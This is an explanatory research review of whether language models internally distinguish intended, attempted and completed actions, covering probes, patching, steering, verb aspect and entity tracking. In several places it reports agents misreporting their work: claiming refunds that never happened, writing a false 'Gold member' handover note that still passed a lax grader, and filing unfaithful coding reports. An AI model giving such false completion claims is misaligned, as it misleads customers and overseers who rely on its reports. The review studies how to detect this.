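# Do Language Models Internally Separate Intending an Action from Completing It?

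## What it would mean for a model to tell an intended action from a completed one

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Such agents handle customer complaints, change flight bookings and edit code. In all of these jobs, the model settles on an action before the action takes effect. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, offers ways to check whether a model's internal activity differs between those two moments.

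Take a customer service agent that receives a request for a refund of $245. Five situations can arise.

| Situation | Call sent? | Refund in the database? | What the agent tells the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans the refund | No | No | "I will refund this order" |
| The agent sends the refund call | Yes | Not yet known | Nothing yet |
| The call fails silently | Yes | No | Could be a report of success or of failure |
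| The refund goes through | Yes | Yes | "Your refund has been processed" |
| The agent claims a refund that never happened | No, or yes without effect | No | "Your refund has been processed" |

A planned action is one the model is set to take but has not yet tried. The refund becomes an attempted action once the agent issues the call, whether or not any money moves. It is completed only if the intended effect is present in the environment, which here means a refund entry in the shop's database. A completion claim is a statement by the agent that it has done something, and it is false if the action did not happen or did not take effect.

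The last row describes a failure observed in practice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined customer service runs in which agents closed with sentences like "your refund of $245 has been processed" although no such refund had occurred. Advani calls this false success and distinguishes it from honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not do what the customer asked. The frequency of false success varies widely between settings.

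Two more terms, record and observation, help describe the silent failure in the third row. The record is the account of an agent's actions in its log, notes or summaries. The observation is the evidence from the environment afterwards, such as tool output or a screen. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) further divides the record into a logged action and an explicit claim of success. A log entry for a failed refund call can be truthful and still mislead a reader who mistakes the attempt for a completed refund.

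### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

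h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. Each layer therefore adds to a running total. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text and runs again.

Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. While the model is writing the refund call, the payment system has not replied, so the hidden states at those tokens cannot contain the outcome. They can contain a plan, or a forecast that the call will work. Evidence of completion enters only with the observation, so a probe that appears to read completion from the tokens of the call is predicting it.

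### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states while the model stays unchanged. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds up the products and b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, such as a few hundred transcripts marked by whether the refund reached the database, and test the probe on transcripts not used for fitting. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The hidden state (2, −1) gives a sum of 1.5 and p = 0.82, which counts as "completed". The hidden state (0, 1) gives −0.5 and p = 0.38, which does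 not.

The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two completed refunds score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the completed refund scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are, as Yuan, Su and Zhu explain in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* (2015). This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it also means that AUROC doesn't show when most of a detector's alarms are false because positive cases are rare. If ten of 1,000 completion claims are false, a detector that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones raises nine correct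 alarms and 99 wrong ones.

Unlike a probe, which only reads hidden states, activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another to see how much of the output it controls. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which a researcher picks two prompts that differ in one key fact, saves the activations from the first, and then runs the second while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" when they copy in the layer-20 hidden state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

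In the refund example, the database could confirm the refund in the first run but not in the second. If the patched model tells the customer that the refund went through, the copied state was sufficient to produce that report. Copying in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, tests whether the state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If two parts of a model can each produce the report alone, disrupting one doesn't change the report, because the other still produces it.

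Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of examples. In an example from Barez and colleagues, v is the average over prompts that a model refuses minus the average over matched prompts that it should answer, and researchers can use it to push the model towards or away from refusing. For refunds, v would be the average after confirmed refunds minus the average after failed ones. Steering with this vector in a run where the refund failed would show whether the model starts reporting success or stops retrying.

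### Three strengths of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is a difference in how the agent behaves after a failed action and after a completed one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a clear example, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 told a customer that it could not honestly say the refund had gone through, "because the refund attempt was blocked by the system". The reply distinguishes an attempt from a completion, but it reveals little about the inside of the model, because the tool had twice returned a message that the order was not eligible for return, and the agent could have paraphrased that message. The study also counted the reply as deceptive because the agent went on to say that the refund "should" follow once someone corrected an eligibility flag, and nothing it had seen guaranteed this.

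Researchers can also ask the model directly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked models in simulated household tasks, among other things, whether the object in hand had already been cleaned, heated or cooled, and which sub-goal came next. These questions come close to asking what is completed and what is planned, but a model's answers need not reflect what drives its next action.

A second kind of evidence is a probe that distinguishes intended from completed actions using the model's hidden states. A probe can succeed even where the model's behaviour looks poor. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a candidate answer was valid with a mean accuracy of 0.66, against 0.50 for the models' own judgements. In 32.0% of samples, the probe was right and the model's stated judgement was wrong. The hidden states of an agent that falsely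 reports a refund might therefore still contain evidence, detectable by a probe, that the refund failed.

The third and strongest kind is an intervention in which changing the internal state changes what the model does or reports. Barez and colleagues give two reasons why a successful probe does not guarantee this. The probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. For instance, after a tool returns an error, the hidden states very likely carry traces of the word "error", as they do of other recent words, but the computation that writes the message to the customer may not use those traces.

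Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that hidden states can reveal how settled a model is on its next move without giving much control over that move. In their test, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to fetch a key and open a door in a text grid. A non-linear readout of hidden states over the last 12 tokens of a stretch of reasoning predicted how settled the model was with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering at the same place produced the target move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the entire 12-token state with one from another run redirected the move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding one sentence to the text, asserting that the model's second choice was correct, was much more effective. It switched the choice every time the model had given its eventual move a probability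 below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even at 0.95 or above.

The comparison is a little uneven, since the readout measured how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move the model chose. As Okcu and colleagues point out about their own result, a failed edit doesn't prove that the information is unused. Redundant copies elsewhere in a network can keep a behaviour going after an edit. Successful steering should also be interpreted with caution, because one added vector may disturb several features at once.

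### Holding the wording fixed

Suppose a researcher gathers 500 transcripts with completed refunds and 500 with failed ones, and a probe separates them almost perfectly. The failed transcripts contain words like "error" and "unfortunately", and the others contain "processed", so the probe may be detecting those words rather than completion. A fair test therefore changes the status of the action while keeping the request, the logged call and the closing claim the same, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues do with matched versions of failed and successful steps. Patching has the same problem because it traces whatever differs between two prompts. If they differ in both the outcome and the word "error", the result cannot separate the effects of the two.

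The text has to differ between the two cases, because the model can learn the outcome only from text. But no single word should be enough to identify the outcome. Suppose a customer wants order A refunded. One database reply reads "order A refunded, order B open" and another reads "order A open, order B refunded". Both contain the same words the same number of times. To tell which reply means the request was completed, the model has to connect the refund to the order the customer asked about.

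A text baseline, which is a classifier that sees only the text, checks whether the design has worked. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one, which counts the words in each prompt, gives rare words more weight, and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe on those counts. The study also tests word pairs, short runs of characters and plain length. Word pairs would tell the two replies above apart, which is a good reason to try several baselines. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond the wording. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' text baseline reached an AUROC of 1.00 in two of three domains. Their probes improved on it only for phone screens, where they scored 0.77 to 0.80 and the baseline scored 0.59.

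The baseline's input should also include everything the model had read or written by that point. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares probes and text predictors on stories, ends the baseline's text at the exact character where the researchers took the hidden state. *Why2Speak* (2026) is less strict. Its probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards, but the classifier used only the prompt. Part of the later advantage could therefore come from information stated openly in the written reasoning.

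Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was barely more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but far better at memorising the tags. It scored 92.8% on the control, which left a selectivity of 4.5 points.

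For refunds, a researcher could create a control by giving each customer a random "completed" or "failed" label and keeping it throughout the data. The researcher may also need to control for position in the transcript, since failures could cluster late in long runs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. Its main probes beat these shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

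*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. The objection is fair, and it shows the limit of the method. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be relying on the word "processed", which is connected to the real labels but not to the random ones. Only a text baseline or matched wording can address this.

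### Whose action, and whose success

Much of the relevant research concerns the actions of people in a text rather than the model's own, so even a careful test can answer the wrong question. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used short stories in which, for example, Mary picks up a football and walks into another room, and tried to recover where each object was after every sentence. A linear probe on one model's hidden states scored 42.0%. A decoder that tracked people and holders separately, allowed for changes between sentences and combined the two with a fixed rule scored 98.1% on the same hidden states. Some of the improvement came from the decoder itself, which had different training labels and a built-in rule, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a weak linear probe result as proof that information is missing.

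The model also doesn't cause what Mary does with the football, whereas when an agent issues a refund, the model itself produces the call, possibly from hidden states that already represented the plan. Once the action is over, though, the agent's log is text like any other, and a model might process it exactly as it would another agent's log. Showing a model the same transcript twice, once as its own work and once as another agent's, would help distinguish these possibilities.

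Completing an action does not guarantee that the whole task succeeds. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited a form and the code behind it, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place". The agent had made the edits, but the changed component did not cover the workflow the task required. A run can also be graded a success when the agent's report is false. In a case from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a GPT-5 airline agent looked up a customer whose profile listed them as "regular", then wrote "Gold member" in its handover note because the customer had insisted on it. The run earned full marks because the grader checked only that the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged.

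Labels from such graders are a poor proxy for whether an action was completed. Advani, for example, looks for false claims only in runs that the grader failed, so false claims in passing runs go uncounted. A probe trained on task success may learn to recognise hard tasks but be unable to detect whether a particular refund reached the customer.

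## How models process sentences about finished and unfinished actions

English verbs mark much of the difference between intending an action and completing it. A shop's log might read "will refund order A", "refunding order A", "tried to refund order A" or "has refunded order A", and each implies a different status for the refund.

### Actions with and without a built-in endpoint

Linguists distinguish tense, which places an event in the past, present or future, from aspect, which concerns how the event unfolds. Aspect depends partly on whether the verb phrase is telic or atelic. A telic phrase, such as "build a house", describes an action with a built-in endpoint. An atelic phrase, such as "run in the park", describes an action without one. The same verb can appear in both kinds of phrase. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) gives the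 example of "swimming in the lake", which is atelic, and "swimming across the lake", which is telic. "Refund the order" is also telic because the action is over once the money has moved.

The progressive ("was building") presents an action as under way, while the perfect ("has built") presents it from the viewpoint of a later moment. Friedrich and colleagues divide building a house into a preparatory phase, a culmination point at which the house becomes complete, and the state that follows. The progressive removes the culmination point and leaves only the preparatory phase.

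The imperfective paradox is the puzzle of what makes "she was building a house" true if no house ever existed. "She was running" entails "she ran", meaning that if the first sentence is true, the second must be too, but "she was building a house" does not entail "she built a house". Any stretch of running counts as running, so someone who stops early has still run, while someone who stops building a house partway through has not built one.

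The linguist David Dowty proposed an answer in 1977, which Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, summarise in terms of "inertia worlds". These are possible worlds in which events continue from the present moment without interruption:

PROG(build a house) is true if the house gets built in every inertia world

A sentence in the progressive (PROG), such as "the builder was building a house," can be true even if the builder ran out of money before finishing. The sentence requires the house to be finished only in inertia worlds, where events continue without interruption, and the real world need not be one. Likewise, "the agent was refunding the order" can be true even if the payment system then timed out. A reader who concludes from this that the customer has the money is treating the real world as an inertia world.

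### Managing, trying and planning

Some verbs imply whether an action happened. "She managed to call" entails that she called, whereas "she tried to call" doesn't entail whether she did. Linguists describe this pattern with a signature, a pair of values showing what the plain sentence and its negation each imply about whether the action happened.

| Verb | "She [verb] to call": did she call? | "She didn't [verb] to call": did she call? |
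|---|---|---|
| manage | Yes | No |
| attempt | Open | No |
| neglect | No | Yes |
| hesitate | Open | Yes |

Readers' judgements roughly follow this pattern, with completed actions rated most likely to have happened, attempted actions next and planned actions least likely. In *Neural models of factuality*, Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018) asked annotators whether events mentioned in web text had happened and how confident they were. They converted the answers to a scale from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly happened). Events after "manage to" averaged 2.78, after "try to" −0.24, after "intend to" −2.02 and after "plan to" −2.42. The low scores for plans partly reflect the instructions, which told annotators to mark future events as not having happened. The average near zero for "try to" could combine attempts that readers thought had worked with attempts they thought had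 failed.

Rudinger and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of network common before today's language models, to predict these ratings from the sentence. The best one's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. Adding hand-made verb signatures to the input barely changed the overall results, perhaps because the networks had already learned the same patterns from examples.

Three years later, in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a sentence in both directions, on seven datasets of such ratings. It scored well on most of them, but largely by associating particular verbs and constructions with particular ratings. In one example, a speaker was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, and then added "it appears I was mistaken". People rated the event at −2, but BERT predicted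 0.98, close to its usual score for "convinced". Among sentences with the same verb and construction, and either all negated or all not, human ratings had a variance of 0.64, compared with 0.19 for BERT's predictions.

### ImperfectiveNLI

In the Soho sentence, as in a report of an interrupted action, a later clause cancels what the earlier one led the reader to expect. Ma and Miyao tested language models on such reports with ImperfectiveNLI, a set of 400 English examples built from 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, with 100 examples in each of four conditions. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must answer "True", "False" or "Unknown".

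| Condition | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted telic | "The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame" (shortened) | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |
| Interrupted atelic | Hail interrupts athletes who were running on the track (paraphrased) | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| Ambiguous telic | "The carpenter was building a gazebo" | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
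| Ambiguous atelic | "The athletes were running on the track" | The athletes ran on the track | True |

The main measure is the rate at which a model wrongly infers completion:

TBR_G = (1/|G|) × Σ 1[ŷ_i = True]

Here G is one of the two telic conditions, |G| is the number of examples in it, ŷ_i is the model's answer to example i, and 1[…] equals 1 when that answer is "True" and 0 otherwise. TBR stands for teleological bias rate. Teleological bias is Ma and Miyao's term for the tendency to assume that goal-directed actions succeed.

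The researchers tested seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the basic prompt, they told each model to act as a strict logician and avoid common-sense assumptions.

| Model | Ambiguous telic: answered "True" (wrong) | Interrupted telic: answered "True" (wrong) | Interrupted telic: answered "False" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
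| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

On the ambiguous atelic sentences, every model answered at least 97% of examples correctly, but a model could do this by always inferring "X did it" from "X was doing it". Ma and Miyao therefore take each model's accuracy on these sentences and subtract the rate at which it wrongly infers completion on ambiguous telic ones. A model that understood the distinction perfectly would score 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44, and no other model scored above 0.06.

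The results for interrupted sentences are more worrying for anyone who wants an agent to notice a failure. These sentences state that something went wrong, but the models still answered that the carpenter had built the gazebo, or the equivalent, in 46% to 75% of cases. Ma and Miyao conclude that the expectation of success overrides the text. Their results support a weaker version of this claim, because mentioning the interruption substantially reduced "True" answers in six of the seven models, for example from 0.94 to 0.50 in Gemma-2-9B. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the best model on the ambiguous sentences, whose rate hardly changed.

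The models also look worse when judged by accuracy than by how often they wrongly infer completion. Gemma-2-9B was correct on only 3% of interrupted telic sentences, but about half of its answers did not assert that the action was completed. Most of these were presumably "Unknown", which is defensible under strict logic because the premise does not rule out that the carpenter resumed work after the storm.

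A simpler explanation than an expectation of success is that the models may be relying on word overlap, as Ma and Miyao acknowledge, because the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words. Asking whether a gazebo now stands in the garden could help separate the two explanations, since that describes the result without repeating the verb. The differences between verbs are some evidence against pure overlap. On interrupted sentences, average accuracy was 18% for verbs of creation such as "build" and 46% for verbs of motion towards a goal such as "cross". But the set includes only eight motion verbs, so a few unusual examples could account for much of the gap.

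### How people answer the same questions

The correct answers in ImperfectiveNLI come from semantic theory, and ordinary speakers often disagree with the theory. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers whether sentences like "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily meant that "I ate a strawberry" was true. For atelic phrases, almost everyone said "yes", as the theory predicts. For telic phrases, participants mostly said "no" to some questions, mostly said "yes" to others, and were split on the rest. Pruś and colleagues suggest that people relied on how easily they could imagine someone abandoning the action, which happens more often with reading a novel than with eating a strawberry.

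In a follow-up, *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) added an interruption to each sentence, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. Answers shifted significantly towards "no" for only about half of the accomplishments, which are telic actions that take time. Some, like "write a novel", had little room to shift because most people had already said "no" without the interruption. Answers for "read a book" did not shift either, probably because people can take it to mean spending some time reading.

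A high rate of "True" answers on ambiguous sentences is therefore not clearly inhuman, even though the models had instructions to ignore common sense. However, Pruś and colleagues found that GPT-4 only partly reproduced the general difference between telic and atelic phrases and predicted people's answers to individual phrases poorly. Even a humanlike habit of assuming completion would be a problem in an agent. A person who assumes that someone finished a strawberry will nearly always be right, but the same assumption about refund calls would hide refunds that were never completed.

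### Prompts, size and newer models

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. One stated the linguistic rule, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to list, before answering, three ways the action could have failed. Llama-3.1-8B's results were typical of most of the models.

| Prompt | Ambiguous telic: accuracy | Ambiguous atelic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.02 | 0.98 |
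| Rule stated | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Three possible failures | 0.97 | 0.00 |

With the last prompt, the model stopped concluding that carpenters had finished their gazebos, but it also stopped concluding that athletes who were running had run, so it still gave the same answer to both kinds of sentence. The rule worked better, but unevenly. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on ambiguous telic sentences to 0.89 but lowered its score on atelic ones to 0.72, and it barely helped Mistral-7B, which reached 0.06. DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept answering "True" to every ambiguous telic sentence, even after listing possible failures.

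Larger models generally did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of wrongly inferred completion on ambiguous telic sentences was 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.53 at 7 billion, 0.61 at 14 billion, 0.09 at 32 billion and 0.16 at 72 billion. Ma and Miyao call the relationship monotonic, but the rate rises twice, and most of the improvement comes between 14 and 32 billion. Accuracy on interrupted telic sentences improved less, peaking at 0.53 in the 32-billion model.

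Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, put a version of the question to GPT-4o and five other models, with and without a short story as context. They scored each possible answer by F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should, and has a maximum of 1. Adding the story raised GPT-4o's F1 for "true" from 0.37 to 0.69 and for "false" from 0.50 to 0.64, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's F1 for "true" from 0.48 to 0.23. No model scored above 0.15 for "unsure", with or without the story. The study is a looser test of the paradox than ImperfectiveNLI because its main example compares "Sam was sleeping well" with "Sam slept well", and sleeping is an activity with no endpoint.

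*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports a related error. Given the sentence "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip", an automatic inference model gave high scores to conclusions that treated the expected event as real. The example comes from an error analysis that includes no rate for this error, and the model is an entailment classifier rather than a leading chat model.

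None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. ImperfectiveNLI appeared that year, but its seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Performance improved within the Qwen2.5 family, so newer and larger models may not make the same errors. The GPT-5.5 agent that told a customer its refund attempt had been blocked distinguished the attempt from its completion, at least in that reply. The 400 examples would be easy to run on current models, ideally with additional sentences in the style of agent logs.

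### Do the models encode the difference and then ignore it?

Ma and Miyao argue that the errors arise when a model produces its answer, and that its internal representations already separate the process from the result. Their evidence is thin. They computed BERT vectors for pairs such as "was building" and "built" and measured how similar the two vectors in each pair were. They then compared this similarity with how often models wrongly inferred completion, for each of four classes of telic verb. If models made errors because they confused the two forms, the classes with the most similar vectors should have had the most errors, but the correlation was negative (r = −0.93, p = 0.07).

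BERT was not one of the seven models that made the errors, so its vectors cannot show what those models encoded. The correlation is based on only four data points and is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The median similarity was also nearly the same for motion verbs (about 0.78) and creation verbs (about 0.75). More basically, "was building" and "built" are different words, so almost any encoder will give them different vectors, even if it doesn't represent whether the gazebo was finished.

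*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the verb forms. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the seven models in ImperfectiveNLI. English combines three tenses with four aspects (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive), which gives twelve forms, from "she drives" to "she will have been driving". For each sentence, the researchers summed the hidden states of all tokens, divided by the square root of the number of tokens, and trained linear probes on the result. On 281 test sentences, the best probes reached an F1 of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models, and 0.92 to 0.93 for the exact combination.

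These two models therefore encode whether a verb is progressive, which supports the first half of Ma and Miyao's claim. But the probes for tense and aspect already scored above 0.90 at the embedding layer, which holds each token's initial vector before any attention step. A sum of these vectors depends only on which tokens occur and how often, so at that layer the probe is effectively a text baseline. Its success shows that words like "will", "been" and "has" reveal the form. Later layers improved the scores, especially for the exact combinations, but had little room to do so.

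Klerings and colleagues also looked for a direction in the space of hidden states for each form:

d = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

Here m is the average hidden state for sentences with that form, and C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to features that vary a lot among those sentences, and dividing by the length makes d a unit vector. They then compared a tense axis (future minus past) with an aspect axis (progressive minus perfect). In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average over all such pairs in the layers that worked best for steering was 0.045 for Llama and 0.118 for Qwen. The models thus represent when an event takes place almost independently of how it unfolds.

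Steering with these directions changed what the models wrote. When the prompt let the models write any sentence, adding a tense direction produced the intended tense in usable text 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Steering aspect worked less often, 66% of the time for Llama and 51% for Qwen. When the prompt's examples called for a different form, success rates ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen.

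The edits also had side effects. Steering towards the present tense turned a sentence about the sun shining into one about a 25-year-old student in the United States. On average, fewer than half of the outputs changed the target property and kept the other one the same, but the rest include failed edits as well as edits that disturbed the other property. In a small set of examples, steering worked best just before the model wrote the verb, while later or longer steering could change the topic or degrade the text.

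### Why the perfect form is not completion

The direction for the perfect would be an unreliable detector of completed actions, even though "has refunded" normally describes a refund that has gone through. The simple past can also report a completed action, as in "The carpenter built a gazebo", and the perfect can describe actions that may not be complete. "The carpenter will have built a gazebo by June" describes the future, "has been building" leaves the outcome open, and "has tried to build" reports only an attempt. Negation keeps the perfect form but reverses the meaning. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the past tense on "He has thought about this", it wrote "He had not thought about anything else", a perfect sentence about something that did not happen.

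The same problem arises when an agent falsely reports that it has completed an action. "I have refunded your order" has the same grammar whether or not the money moved, so a probe for the perfect aspect would give the same reading in both cases. Steering an agent from "I am refunding your order" towards the perfect might even cause a false report, by making it write "I have refunded your order" without changing any internal estimate of whether the refund had gone through.

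A direction that represented completion would have to give similar readings for "built the gazebo", "has built the gazebo" and "managed to build the gazebo", and these would have to differ from its readings for "has tried to build" and "has not built". It would also have to respond to evidence of completion that contains no finite verb, such as the database row "order A: refunded".

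## Whether models keep track of what an action changed

A completed action changes the state of something. Once a refund goes through, order A has a new status, and that status is the same whether the log uses "refunded", "has refunded" or "managed to refund". A model that kept track of every order's current status could therefore represent the refund as complete by representing order A as refunded, without any marker for the verb. Researchers use the term "entity tracking" for following people and things through a text as events change them.

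### Early evidence

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of the situation a text describes in BART and T5, two models that encode a whole text before generating a continuation. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions, such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. Linear probes recovered the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers. The researchers also took a text in which the first beaker is emptied and replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from a text in which the second beaker is emptied instead. After this edit, 75% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, up from 38%.

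In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) found that the probes succeeded mostly on easy cases. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states were the same as at the start. Many others were empty, which a single word like "drain" can reveal. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, where the answer depended on combining the starting contents with later instructions. The editing experiment has a similar weakness because it involved only emptied beakers.

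Kim and Schuster then designed the box task, which several later studies adopted. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model must complete a sentence about one box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents, but a GPT-3.5 model named the exact contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the same box. Training on code seemed to help, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found the same benefit in open models.

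Newer models do much better, at least on simple stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models and 48 people on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. In a multiple-choice version, people picked the right final location 79.3% of the time. Models with as few as 410 million parameters did about as well, and two models with around 70 billion parameters scored near the maximum.

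A correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. The model must at least connect each object to its box, which researchers call binding. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced binding in Llama-7B, using boxes whose contents never changed. An attention step has many heads running in parallel, each copying information from its own selection of earlier tokens. A circuit of 72 heads, in four groups, reproduced the model's full performance on the task. When a question named a box, the heads passed along the position of the matching phrase, such as "third in the list", and the last group used it to find the object and copy its name.

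### One box or all of them

This circuit looks up a fact that stays the same. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes such lookup from maintaining a state that each new event updates. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated which of the two happens when the contents of the boxes change. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. A shortened input in their format might read:

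> The lamp is in Box 0, the coin is in Box 1, the rope and the cup are in Box 2. Put the key into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Box 1 contains the

The correct continuation is "coin and the key". If the model updated its record of the boxes' contents after every sentence, the hidden state at the final "the" should also encode that the lamp is in Box 0 and that the cup is gone, even though the question is about neither. Tang and colleagues trained one set of linear probes to predict which box, if any, each object was in, and another to predict only whether each object was in the box the question was about. They scored both sets only on objects mentioned in the text, because a probe could otherwise do well by answering "absent" for nearly all of the 100 possible objects.

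The probes for all boxes scored below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model works out the state of one box once the question identifies it, rather than keeping track of the boxes throughout.

Tang and colleagues also tested two other ways in which the model could have updated its record of the boxes step by step. It might have stored the new state of Box 1 at the end of "Put the key into Box 1". But when probes at that point predicted that an object was in the box, they were right only 13% of the time, compared with 57% at the final "the". Alternatively, the model might have applied the operations in order as the final token passed through the layers. In that case, the older states of the box should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but the researchers found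 no such pattern.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 somewhat overstates the difference, because choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no. CodeLlama-13B may also lack a full representation of the boxes' contents simply because it was bad at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it named the exact contents of non-empty boxes in at most 28.5% of cases. Llama-3.1-70B is more capable and its probes showed the same pattern, but it also scored only 26% to 56% without worked examples. This objection applies less to the test across layers, which used only examples that the models had answered correctly.

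### How a model adds an object to a box

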